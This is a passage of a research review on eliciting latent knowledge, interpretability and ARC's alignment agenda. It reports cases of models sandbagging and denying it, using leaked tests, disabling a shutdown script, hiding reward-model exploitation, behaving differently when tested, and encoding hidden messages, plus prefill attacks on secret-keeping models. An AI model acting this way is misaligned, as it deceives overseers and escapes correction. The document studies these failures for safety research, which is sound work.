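He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, but people invented birth control. Much of their later ability came from culture and textbooks rather than genes. An AI might likewise gain most of its abilities from something other than gradient descent, and it might lose the goals its developers trained into it.

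For ELK, Soares wrote an imaginary conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, since Christiano had been on holiday when Soares last tried to understand the plan. In this version, developers train a reporter alongside the AI. When the reporter reveals that the AI is considering deception, they use gradient descent to train the deception out. Soares sees two problems:

- If the AI's new abilities didn't come from gradient descent, developers may not be able to correct it quickly that way.
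- The AI's concepts may suddenly become impossible for the reporter to interpret. Soares imagines scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. You might learn to decode what they see, and then find your tools of little use once one species starts thinking about topology.

A reporter that did keep up would itself have to be very capable. Developers would then need to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn, which is the problem they started with. Soares concluded that the plan was "mostly just assuming its way out from under the hard problem".

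He still thought some problems were worth posing. He believed that getting an AI to reliably maximise diamond would be an enormous advance, and he praised Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the concepts that very different minds might share, for aiming at the right target. But he complained that most newcomers chose goals that would help little even if achieved. He thought the central problem was only ordinarily difficult but that almost nobody was working on it, and he predicted "death by problem not assailed".

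#### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered that the sharp left turn was too vague to guide research. ARC already considers abilities that might reach far beyond training. An AI might have a causal model that holds in new settings, reason through longer chains of logic, or keep learning by trial and error after deployment. For each ability, ARC asks whether a proposed alignment method would keep up. Christiano found real difficulties this way, but none that ruled out the approach. He asked Soares to describe what the AI would be computing when the reporter failed.

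Christiano also thought Soares had misunderstood the reporter. ARC usually imagines that developers have a good reporter before one small step of gradient descent, and asks how they could find a good one after that step, so the reporter doesn't have to decode a finished alien mind. Finding one may be impossible, but that difficulty would be part of ELK rather than something ELK leaves out. He expected problems caused by gradient descent to be the most likely to occur, and saw no particular argument that the remaining ones were harder.

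Christiano compared Soares's position to telling a cryptographer that the real difficulty is that security is hard, so they shouldn't work on man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone secretly relays and alters messages between two people. A cryptographer who prevents one kind of attack hasn't made the internet safe, but they have made progress and may learn something about other attacks.

Wentworth thought this reply assumed too much, because finding a faithful statement of the problem may itself be the hard part. In his view, researchers who notice similar obstacles in many strategies should try to work out what the obstacles have in common, and meanwhile be wary of strategies that ignore them. Otherwise they will neglect whatever they can't yet state clearly. If he is right, preferring well-posed problems biases research towards the parts of alignment that people already understand.

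Christiano replied that a problem can be concrete without being formal, as long as you can give examples of it and explain why it makes particular methods fail. He was happy to look for a deeper pattern in such examples, but didn't think anyone had found the sharp left turn that way, since existing strategies fail for much more basic reasons. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, added that people following Wentworth's advice could spend a very long time trying to state a difficulty that doesn't exist.

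Christiano makes the stronger argument about ELK, because he describes what a reporter would have to do at each step and Soares doesn't describe a case in which it fails. But this doesn't show that ELK addresses Soares's main concern. Someone replying for ARC wrote that ELK was meant to help developers judge the consequences of an AI's actions, not to solve the sharp left turn, and that controlling the AI's own goals was a separate task.

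How much this matters depends on whether a sharp left turn is likely. Rohin Shah thought it wasn't, so he did not usually work on it. Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposing argument that alignment generalises further than abilities do, and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI. A commenter on the review was optimistic because developers can learn from each generation of models and fix what was missing before the next. Another participant replied that a sharp turn could still happen even though none has so far.

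Soares wrote that his view did not predict many further warning signs before the turn, so well-behaved models in the meantime would do little to change his mind. This makes his claim hard to test, and it makes it hard for anyone who accepts the claim to tell which precise problems are worth solving.

### Learning from models that fail

Many researchers now think they can avoid these arguments by studying failures in real models. Armstrong had come to this view by 2022, after years of work on how goals change with an AI's model of the world. He thought philosophy and mathematics had been useful but had little more to contribute, at least temporarily, and that experiments would produce the next theoretical insights.

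Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) makes the case in detail. The company's interpretability team, which studies how neural networks work inside, had hoped to reverse-engineer them completely. It gave up that aim to work on problems where current models can provide feedback. Nanda (2025) presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

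#### A precise measure that taught little

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, programs meant to break a network's internal activity into separate, understandable features. Researchers compared them by how accurately they reproduced that activity from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be before the features were useful. The team felt it learned little in the first six months about whether the approach would work.

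It learned much more by trying to use the features. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from them would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features were good for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but simpler methods were usually better when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

DeepMind now recommends choosing a "proxy task", a test on current models that measures progress towards a larger goal. Success at the task should give researchers reason to believe they are closer to that goal. Reproducing a network's activity didn't meet this standard, even though the task was precise and used real models. A clear score can therefore misdirect experimental work as well as research on imagined failures.

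#### Two failures in real models

When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action in them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction associated with being tested by comparing the model's internal activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted this direction while the model was running, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

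In DeepMind's other example, researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish them all. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when they had asked it to allow the shutdown. They read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Someone who had seen only the behaviour might have taken it for the kind of failure that theorists of the shutdown problem worry about.

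The first example partly supports the theorists, though. DeepMind notes that people had predicted for many years that models would behave differently in tests, but that nobody had observed more than minor cases before 2025. Those who took the prediction seriously knew what a score of zero might mean. But nobody could tell from the prediction which method would work, and researchers found that out by trying several on a model that had the problem.

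DeepMind says researchers should usually wait for better models if the available proxy tasks are very poor, a conclusion ARC would reject. For example, future systems may reason in lists of numbers that people can't read. DeepMind considers detecting deception in such systems extremely important, but it knows too little about what they will be like to study the question productively. By this rule, ARC should probably have waited in 2021, when models were too weak to show many of the failures it cared about.

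#### Seeing a failure is not the same as fixing it

Christiano's main reply in 2026 is that we may not learn what to do from the failures. Developers can penalise bad behaviour, but the model may then try harder to avoid getting caught, and a more capable model would do so more successfully. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that evidence from the last few years has only made this more likely. Seeing this happen again wouldn't suggest a new method, and he expects developers who slow down in response to gain months or years, not decades. They would also be busy with immediate threats, so he wants people to do some of the thinking beforehand.

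The Sonnet case fits Christiano's argument better than it first appears to. He thinks better detection is important, but worries that developers who find misalignment may have no good response. Anthropic at least partly repaired the test and learned that the model sometimes misbehaved, but that is different from knowing how to train a model that doesn't.

He accepts much of the sceptics' case too. He now believes that the large majority of alignment work should aim at scientific understanding and only a little should go to fundamentally new methods. In the comments, he says that developers of modern systems aren't pushing existing methods to their limits, and calls this one of the main arguments against a project like ARC. If those methods could work but developers use them badly, helping them do better may be worth more than preparing a replacement.

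Christiano also argues that with a precise problem, you can tell when you have failed. ARC can't yet explain even the small networks in its AlgZoo collection to its own standard. He doubts that anyone else can either, but because ARC has a fairly precise idea of what an explanation is, "it's obvious that we're not done yet". DeepMind wants proxy tasks for much the same reason, to stop researchers from fooling themselves. DeepMind is more suspicious than ARC of very small models, because they may have quirks that larger ones don't share. ARC hopes that methods developed on small networks will keep working on bigger ones as it applies more computation.

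Some researchers think that demanding quick results is the greater danger. Commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Ngo argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important discoveries will be used, and imagined Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. He felt that in the field "everyone sure seems to have given up". A reply argued that smaller steps produce the vast majority of progress in the world, and that many people expect them to reduce the risk from AI substantially.

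Google DeepMind concedes that basic science may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that its own team disagrees about how much of it to do. It also describes the different approach of Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic. One of his projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and went on for a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers eventually found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to its assistant character, and only then had something precise to test. By that account, starting with a precise task, whether DeepMind's kind or ARC's, might have prevented the discovery.

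### Three questions of fact

Much of this disagreement concerns judgments about what makes good research, but three questions have answers that evidence could support or undermine.

1. **Do trained models show the difficulty?** If models know things that they fail to report, or extend learned goals in ways their developers didn't intend, then the problems are about AI that people build. If honesty on easy questions usually carries over to hard ones, the sceptics have a better case. Evidence from current models would count for less with Soares, who expects the worst trouble to come suddenly.
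2. **Did useful research follow?** Later papers may cite ELK or ontological crises without depending on them. The stronger evidence would be a method or result that researchers found because someone had posed the problem, and that they probably wouldn't have found as soon otherwise.
3. **Did decisions improve?** Researchers chose what to work on and funders chose what to pay for. The problems helped if those people chose better than they would have without them, and did harm if they passed over more valuable work.

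Whether a problem describes a real difficulty may not determine whether it leads to useful research. ELK could describe a real difficulty without leading to useful research, and de Blanc's paper could have started useful research even if nobody ever builds the agent it describes.

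## Whether trained models show the difficulty the problem describes

ELK depends on the claim that trained models can hold information their answers don't reveal. In 2021 the argument for this was mostly about imagined predictors. Researchers have since run experiments on language models. These may show that a model contains information it doesn't express, or that researchers can extract such information when they know the right answer and so can check their method. ELK requires extracting the information when nobody can check the answer, which is harder. The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only on questions people can't check, so a method can do well on every question they can check and still produce the wrong reporter.

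### A direction for truth

When a language model processes a text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that extracts a fact from these numbers. Researchers usually train probes on labelled examples, but nobody can supply the labels in ELK's hard cases. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained a probe without labels.

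Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses a logical property of truth. They turn a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". The model reads both, and the probe gives each a probability of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Exactly one of them is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1. Training minimises

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²,

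averaged over all the questions. The expression on the left of the plus sign penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the one on the right stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that gives 0.9 and 0.8 has a loss of 1.13. Burns and colleagues also subtract the average activation for each kind of answer, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "Yes".

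They tested six models on ten datasets covering tasks such as judging film reviews, sorting articles by topic and answering common-sense questions. The averages below leave out one model, which had already been trained on most of the datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model | 62.8% |
| Asking the model and correcting its bias towards one answer | 67.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 71.2% |
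| A probe trained on the right answers | 83.7% |

Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models by first showing them questions with wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's activations evidently still contained right answers that the model had stopped giving. This is good evidence that a model can contain information that its answers don't reflect, though it comes from only one of the six models.

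The method was less independent of human knowledge than it sounds. The probe sorts answers into two groups, but its training doesn't determine which group is true. To score the probe, Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, which required knowing the right answers. They describe a way to avoid needing those answers in principle.

They start their introduction by observing that a model trained to imitate people may learn their mistakes, and that a model trained on human ratings may make errors the raters can't detect. The introduction doesn't mention ELK, but this is close to the concern behind ELK, and EleutherAI built its ELK project on their method.

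### What the probe had found

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to pass their consistency test. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no property of a question can pass it. For example, a probe could give *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. The probe that training finds therefore depends on which property is most prominent in the activations.

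Farquhar and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and two versions of a smaller model. In one experiment, they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt about a film review. The probes became no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many detected the added word perfectly.

In another experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everybody copies, and gave her opinion of each review. The probes learned to predict it. In a subtler version, the prompt described only Alice's general attitude, in the same words every time. On texts about companies, almost half the probes still learned to predict her opinion.

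Other work pointed to the same weakness. Scott Emmons had found that a standard statistical method, applied to the same pairs of answers, was about 97–98% as effective, so the consistency rule added little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two answers, but the next most prominent difference need not reflect knowledge.

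ELK's distinction between human simulators and direct translators explains part of this failure. Someone who is 90% sure the diamond is in the room is 10% sure it isn't, so a human simulator passes the consistency test as easily as a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues had expected bad reporters to get past consistency checks, and a breaker could have raised that objection before anyone ran the method. The probe that reports Alice's opinion is a small-scale human simulator, because it gives the right answer only when Alice does. Farquhar and colleagues cite ELK as a reason to find out what models know. They expect later methods to have the same trouble telling a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

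But a breaker who thought only about human simulators would have missed the simplest failure, a probe that detects "Banana" and simulates no one. The theoretical argument also doesn't show how often the method fails. The method did quite well with ordinary prompts, apparently because the right answer was then the most prominent feature, and researchers had to run experiments to find out when some other feature was more prominent.

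### Errors and secrets that researchers put there

To measure whether a method extracts what a model knows, researchers need a model whose answers differ from its knowledge, and they need to know what that knowledge is. The simplest way to get both is to create the difference deliberately, as Mallen and colleagues did in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) by training models to answer wrongly in marked contexts. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes could recover the correct answers from the models' activations even when their outputs were wrong. Also in 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues worked on detecting tampered measurements, the task closest to the SmartVault.

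In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word didn't appear in the training data, so the model had to infer it. They extended this work to three kinds of model in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025).

| Model | What it hides | Main training data | What an auditor has to guess |
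|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word, such as "gold" | 300 conversations with hints | The word, in one guess |
| Secret Side Constraint | An encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish | 43,000 examples | The instruction, in five guesses |
| User Gender | Whether the user is a man or a woman | 500 questions and answers | The gender, in one guess |

The researchers trained each model to use its secret but avoid revealing it. The User Gender model, for example, gives advice suited to a woman but says it has no information about the user's gender. The researchers tell the auditor, a smaller language model, what kind of secret to look for and give it one conversation and the output of one tool.

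The most successful tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. The auditor can also have the model write the user's next message, since training had mainly taught it to keep the secret when speaking as the assistant. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time with User Gender and Secret Side Constraint. They did worse with Taboo because training had strongly suppressed the English word, but asking for the word in another language helped.

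Tools that read the activations also improved the auditor's guesses. One of them, the logit lens, shows which words the model would rate most likely if its computation stopped at an intermediate layer. The tools gave almost no help on models without the secret, so the useful information came from the secret itself. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, these tools were less effective than prefill attacks. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without activating its knowledge of the secret, which leaves little for the tools to find.

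The researchers also found a mistake in their earlier draft. They had trained the Taboo and User Gender models on so little unrelated text that the models' activations were biased towards the secret all the time. This made the internal tools look unrealistically good on Taboo. They added ten times as much ordinary chat data as secret-related data and reran the experiments.

These results show that researchers can extract a secret when they already know it and can score guesses against it. But the researchers chose these secrets, and each fits into a few words. Cywiński and colleagues warn that secrets arising in ordinary training may be more spread out inside a model and harder to find. Prefill attacks work because the model can already produce the secret in words. ELK's predictor may never have learned to put its information about the diamond into words, in which case no opening phrase would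 elicit it.

The earlier paper borrows ELK's name, but the later one doesn't cite the ELK report and is instead motivated by incidents with real models. OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed on a fictional test and denied it when asked, and other models used leaked test cases to solve coding problems without saying so. Compared with any planted secret, these incidents are stronger evidence that ordinary training can produce models that withhold information.

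### Probes and training for honesty

An honesty probe is a classifier that researchers train on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and then apply to new ones. Such simple probes can work because language models represent truth and falsehood linearly, as Marks and Tegmark found in 2024. A single direction in the activations can therefore separate the two.

*MechELK* (2026) combines several tools of this kind. It finds the parts of a network that seem to hold the relevant knowledge, tests whether they do, and adjusts the activations so that the knowledge shows up in the output. It identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive, but researchers need to know the right answer to tell that the model's answer is wrong.

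Honesty probes also face ELK's difficulty because of their labels. If people label only statements they understand, a probe for what is true and a probe for what people would call true fit the labels equally well. *MechELK*'s test is meant to exclude spurious correlations, and it might well catch a probe that detects "Banana". It is less clear that it would catch a human simulator, because a model that predicts human writing has to represent what people believe and uses that information to produce its output.

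Two methods from 2026 train the model itself to be more honest. *Split Personality Training*, which cites ELK as part of its motivation, trains a second personality inside the model. This personality can access the model's internal states and report on them, so researchers don't need a separate program to read the activations.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses ELK's two reporters to explain its aim. During training, the model learns to answer under oversight that ranges from poor to good. After deployment, developers ask it to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator, hoping this brings out knowledge no actual evaluator has. The paper also cites earlier findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that they improve at this with scale.

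This method is aimed at cases people can't check, but a breaker can reply that a model that has seen better and better evaluators may learn to imitate a very careful person, like the watcher who checks for all hundred camera flaws. An "ideal" evaluator would then be the most careful person the model can simulate, and that person still wouldn't know about the transistors. Training can't rule this out, because nobody can provide examples labelled by an ideal evaluator.

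### Describing activations in words

Researchers have also trained models to describe activations in ordinary language. In *LatentQA*, a language model learns to answer open-ended questions about activations, such as what the assistant in a conversation is trying to do. Karvonen and colleagues call these models activation oracles. Training them requires questions with known answers, which usually come from the text that produced the activations. On other kinds of questions, the oracles have to generalise, and they can be confidently wrong. When asked why a model had answered a question about electronic locks as it did, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

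Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without known answers. They use two extra copies of the model they want to study. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards both for getting close to the original, and the researchers measure success by

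1 − (average squared error) ÷ (average squared distance from the mean activation).

The score is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the mean, and 1 if it is always exactly right. Training both copies on summaries written by Claude gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. This was done for three of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

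#### Two failures ARC had described

This closely resembles a proposal from the ELK contest, in which the owners reward a reporter if its answers help a second AI work out the numbers inside the predictor. ARC had objected that the reporter could send hidden codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for codes by shuffling the points in each description, paraphrasing it, or translating it into French. These changes should have destroyed any code in the wording, but the reconstructions became only slightly worse. In some early runs without the Claude summaries, though, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The researchers think enough training would probably produce hidden codes.

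ARC had also warned that a reporter could make up details and use them to pass on information. The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer's description may include a particular king the text doesn't mention. Deleting a true claim from a description usually worsens the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim that fits the topic worsens it more than deleting an unrelated false one. This suggests that some false claims help the reconstructor, presumably because the wrong king still indicates the right dynasty. So rewarding a reporter for being useful doesn't make it truthful, as ARC's breaker had argued, though the effect was mild in these experiments.

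#### Evidence that the descriptions are about something real

The researchers have some reason to trust the general themes of the descriptions. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet, the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, then used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations. About half the time, the model then changed its rhyme to match. Christiano and colleagues counted it as one sign of knowledge when part of a model's computation tracks a fact and this helps explain what the model does. The change in rhyme is fairly direct evidence of that kind.

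A better example for ELK comes from an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. At first, nobody could explain why. The descriptions suggested that the model had decided, on very little evidence, that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. The descriptions had pointed to an answer before anyone knew it, although people could check it easily once they knew where to look.

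#### Does the model know it is being tested?

The researchers also used the descriptions to look for cases where a model suspects a test without saying so, though they have no way to check whether it does. In one simulation, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced but chose not to. Its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

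Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language summary of the work, reports that the descriptions showed signs of such suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure was 16% in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, where the model never voiced any suspicion, and below 1% in real use.

Since nobody can observe the model's belief, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their measure changed when the belief should change. They compared tests with real conversations, rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and adjusted the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. The measure generally changed as they predicted.

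These checks are sensible, but a worse reporter could pass some of them. A program that judged only how much a conversation *looked* like a test would also flag more tests than real conversations, and would flag fewer prompts after they were rewritten to be realistic. Adjusting the activations is more informative because the prompt stays the same. The verbalizer also receives only one activation at a time, never the conversation, so it has less opportunity to guess. Even so, the researchers say their figures are useful only for comparisons. In the blackmail simulation, the measure found less suspicion than the model had openly expressed, partly because the researchers had sampled only fifty points in each long response.

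#### Finding a hidden motive

They also tried the method on a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Anthropic had trained it on documents about an invented academic study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Another language model, acting as the auditor, had to find the common cause of the odd behaviour.

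Auditors who could read the descriptions but not the training data succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time. Without the descriptions, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's activations. The researchers attribute the improvement to "eliciting the latent knowledge of the model organism", meaning the specially trained model. The result is more impressive because the verbalizer had never trained on the invented study, though it started as a copy of the model that had.

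Knowing the answer also helped the researchers set up the tool. They read the activations at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for the hidden motive. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not what connected them. Someone investigating an unknown motive wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

### From research to monitoring

Anthropic is now relying more on this kind of work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. One reason is that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor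 than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring tools that inspect a model's activations directly. Anthropic had already used the verbalizer's descriptions to audit Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. But the descriptions can be wrong, and producing them takes too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training. Other tools for reading activations are improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one that identifies the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessors.

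These developments make ELK's starting point more realistic than it was in 2021. People can learn less from what the models write, and developers have practical reasons to look for what the models leave out. But a monitor can be useful long before anyone solves ELK. If it catches one deception in five, developers can investigate that one. For ELK, the four it misses matter just as much, especially if they are the ones people understand least.

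### When nobody can check

There is strong evidence that models contain information they don't express. There is also fairly strong evidence that researchers can extract some of it when they know the right answer, although which methods work best depends on the model, and even those often fail. There is very little evidence about cases where nobody can check the answer. The work on test awareness comes closest to addressing these cases, but it shows only that a measure moves in the expected direction.

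Researchers could get better evidence by creating a gap between what judges know and what is true. The judges would see only part of what happened, like the owners watching the vault's camera, and would label the training examples as best they could. A separate group would know what really happened but keep it secret until the end. Another team would train a reporter on the judges' labels and choose its layers, prompts and thresholds without any hints about what happened.

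The important test cases are those where the judges are wrong and the model has the information to do better. Overall accuracy would hide the difference between a human simulator and a direct translator. Suppose the judges get 50 of 1,000 test questions wrong. A perfect human simulator makes the same 50 mistakes and scores 95%. A direct translator that makes random mistakes on 5% of the questions also scores about 95%. But on the 50 questions the judges got wrong, the human simulator gets none right and the direct translator gets about 47.

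The researchers would also need separate evidence that the model knew the answers to those 50 questions, because otherwise a wrong answer might only mean that it didn't know the right one. They could apply Christiano and colleagues' test by looking for correct predictions that depend on the hidden fact, such as a prediction that the fake screen will rip an hour later.

The experiment would be worth repeating with different judges, such as students, experts and experts with AI assistants. If a reporter trained on the students' labels were just as truthful about things only the experts understood, that would be some reason to expect a reporter trained on the experts' labels to be truthful about things the experts don't understand. If it became less truthful as the gap in understanding widened, the human simulator would look like a real danger and not just a possible one.

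Researchers could also test a reporter on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. They could ask it what a model predicts for a laboratory experiment and why, record the answers, and run the experiment afterwards. This would prevent anyone from adjusting the method to fit the result. The test would still cover only facts that people can eventually check, and a model that recognised it might be honest only while it lasted. So we would learn more from a failure in any of these experiments than from a success. Developers would have good reason not to rely on a reporter that repeated the judges' mistakes when the model had the correct information, but if it passed, they would still have to decide how far to trust it on questions that nobody will ever be able to answer independently.

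## What research grew out of the problems

No experiment has shown that a reporter stays truthful when nobody can check its answers, so ELK remains unsolved. An unsolved problem can still lead to useful research. People have worked for years on ELK, the obfuscated arguments problem and the shutdown problem, with quite different results. Whether somebody would have done the same work anyway is a separate question.

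### From ELK to explanations

Most strategies in the ELK report try to train a reporter. By November 2022, ARC had a different idea, which its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains using the vault. In the training examples nobody has tampered with anything, so the diamond appears on camera because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If the owners had an explanation of how the predictor's weights lead it to forecast this, they could check whether that explanation still applies on a new input. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but no longer comes from one stable object. The explanation would no longer apply, so the owners would know that something was wrong, even if they didn't know what.

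ARC calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection*. It doesn't require training a reporter, so the owners don't have to worry about getting a human simulator. It might also catch an AI that gives honest answers in training only because it expects to be corrected otherwise. ARC also suggested small practice problems. In one, two sensors in the Game of Life usually go off 200 steps apart because a glider travels from one to the other. A good detector should notice when two separate gliders happen to set them off 200 steps apart. Researchers later tried such detectors on language models and found them promising for low-stakes uses but not reliable enough for high-stakes ones.

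The plan depends on explanations that a computer can find and check, but ARC had no definition of such an explanation. It wanted something like the arguments mathematicians use when they can't find a proof, because nobody expects to prove that a large network will forecast a stable diamond.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, give the example of twin primes, which are pairs of primes *x* and *x* + 2. A random number up to *N* is prime with probability of about 1/ln *N*. If we know nothing about how the two numbers are related, we can treat them as independent and expect about

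*N* × (1/ln *N*) × (1/ln *N*) = *N*/(ln *N*)²

twin primes up to *N*. This grows without limit, which suggests that there are infinitely many. The same argument gives the same answer for *x* and *x* + 1, where it is wrong, because one of the two is always even. Anyone who points this out has given a reason to revise the estimate. For twin primes, the known corrections raise it by only about 30%.

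A *heuristic estimator* is a program that makes such estimates and revises them when it receives new arguments. Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that a good one should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates. This rules out a program that takes the midpoint of whatever bounds people have proved. Let *A* and *B* each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. Exactly one of *AB*, *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*) equals 1, so they add up to 1. But the program estimates each as ½, the midpoint of 0 and 1, so its estimates add up to 2.

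ARC knew of no estimator with all six properties, and after a year of work on an earlier unsolved problem, it made finding a good one its main open problem. It later added to the list of properties in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), which explores the idea that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. But Jacob Hilton, discussing his overview *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024), thought in hindsight that ARC had concentrated too much on specific requirements like these.

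### Estimating what almost never happens

By 2024, ARC was working on two main problems. The first was ELK, where its most promising approach was mechanistic anomaly detection. The second was keeping an AI aligned in unfamiliar situations. For this, ARC studied *low probability estimation*, which means estimating how often a model does something so rare that testers would probably never see it.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several methods on three small language models. Wu and Hilton generated random inputs, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of code, and chose words that a model would produce next on somewhere between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model, which is usually too few to see the word even once. To find the true rates, they ran the models about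 4.3 billion times.

Some of the methods search for inputs that produce the rare word, then correct for the bias this introduces. Another, closer to ARC's ideas, works even if none of the sampled inputs produces the word. It records the model's activations on *n* inputs and splits each activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns *n* real examples into *n*² artificial ones, or more than four billion from 65,536 inputs.

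Both approaches beat plain sampling, and searching usually did better. ARC remained interested in the other approach because a search can fail completely. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a particular password, finding such an input may be as hard as guessing the password.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), Parulekar and Liu of Johns Hopkins University examined why ARC's method goes wrong. The two parts can be uncorrelated without being independent, and extreme values in language models' activations make the difference matter. As a result, the method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. They developed another method that approaches the rare event in stages and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each stage to the next.

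When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did better than ARC's on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, ARC's method could do better, so someone estimating the chance of a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC set itself a more definite goal, to understand networks well enough to predict their average behaviour at least as accurately as someone who tests them on random inputs. Eric Neyman explains the idea in ARC's *Competing with sampling*. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once. Each holds for one input in a million, and they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is

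10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Testers would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see a catastrophe. If they know that the three conditions for it are independent, they can estimate the probability of each separately with about a million inputs and multiply the results, using about three million inputs in total.

The shortcut depends on knowing that the conditions are independent. If they had a common cause and always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC therefore needs an explanation of the model that would reveal such a connection. It doesn't expect people to read the explanation, which might be as long as the model's list of parameters and just as hard to understand.

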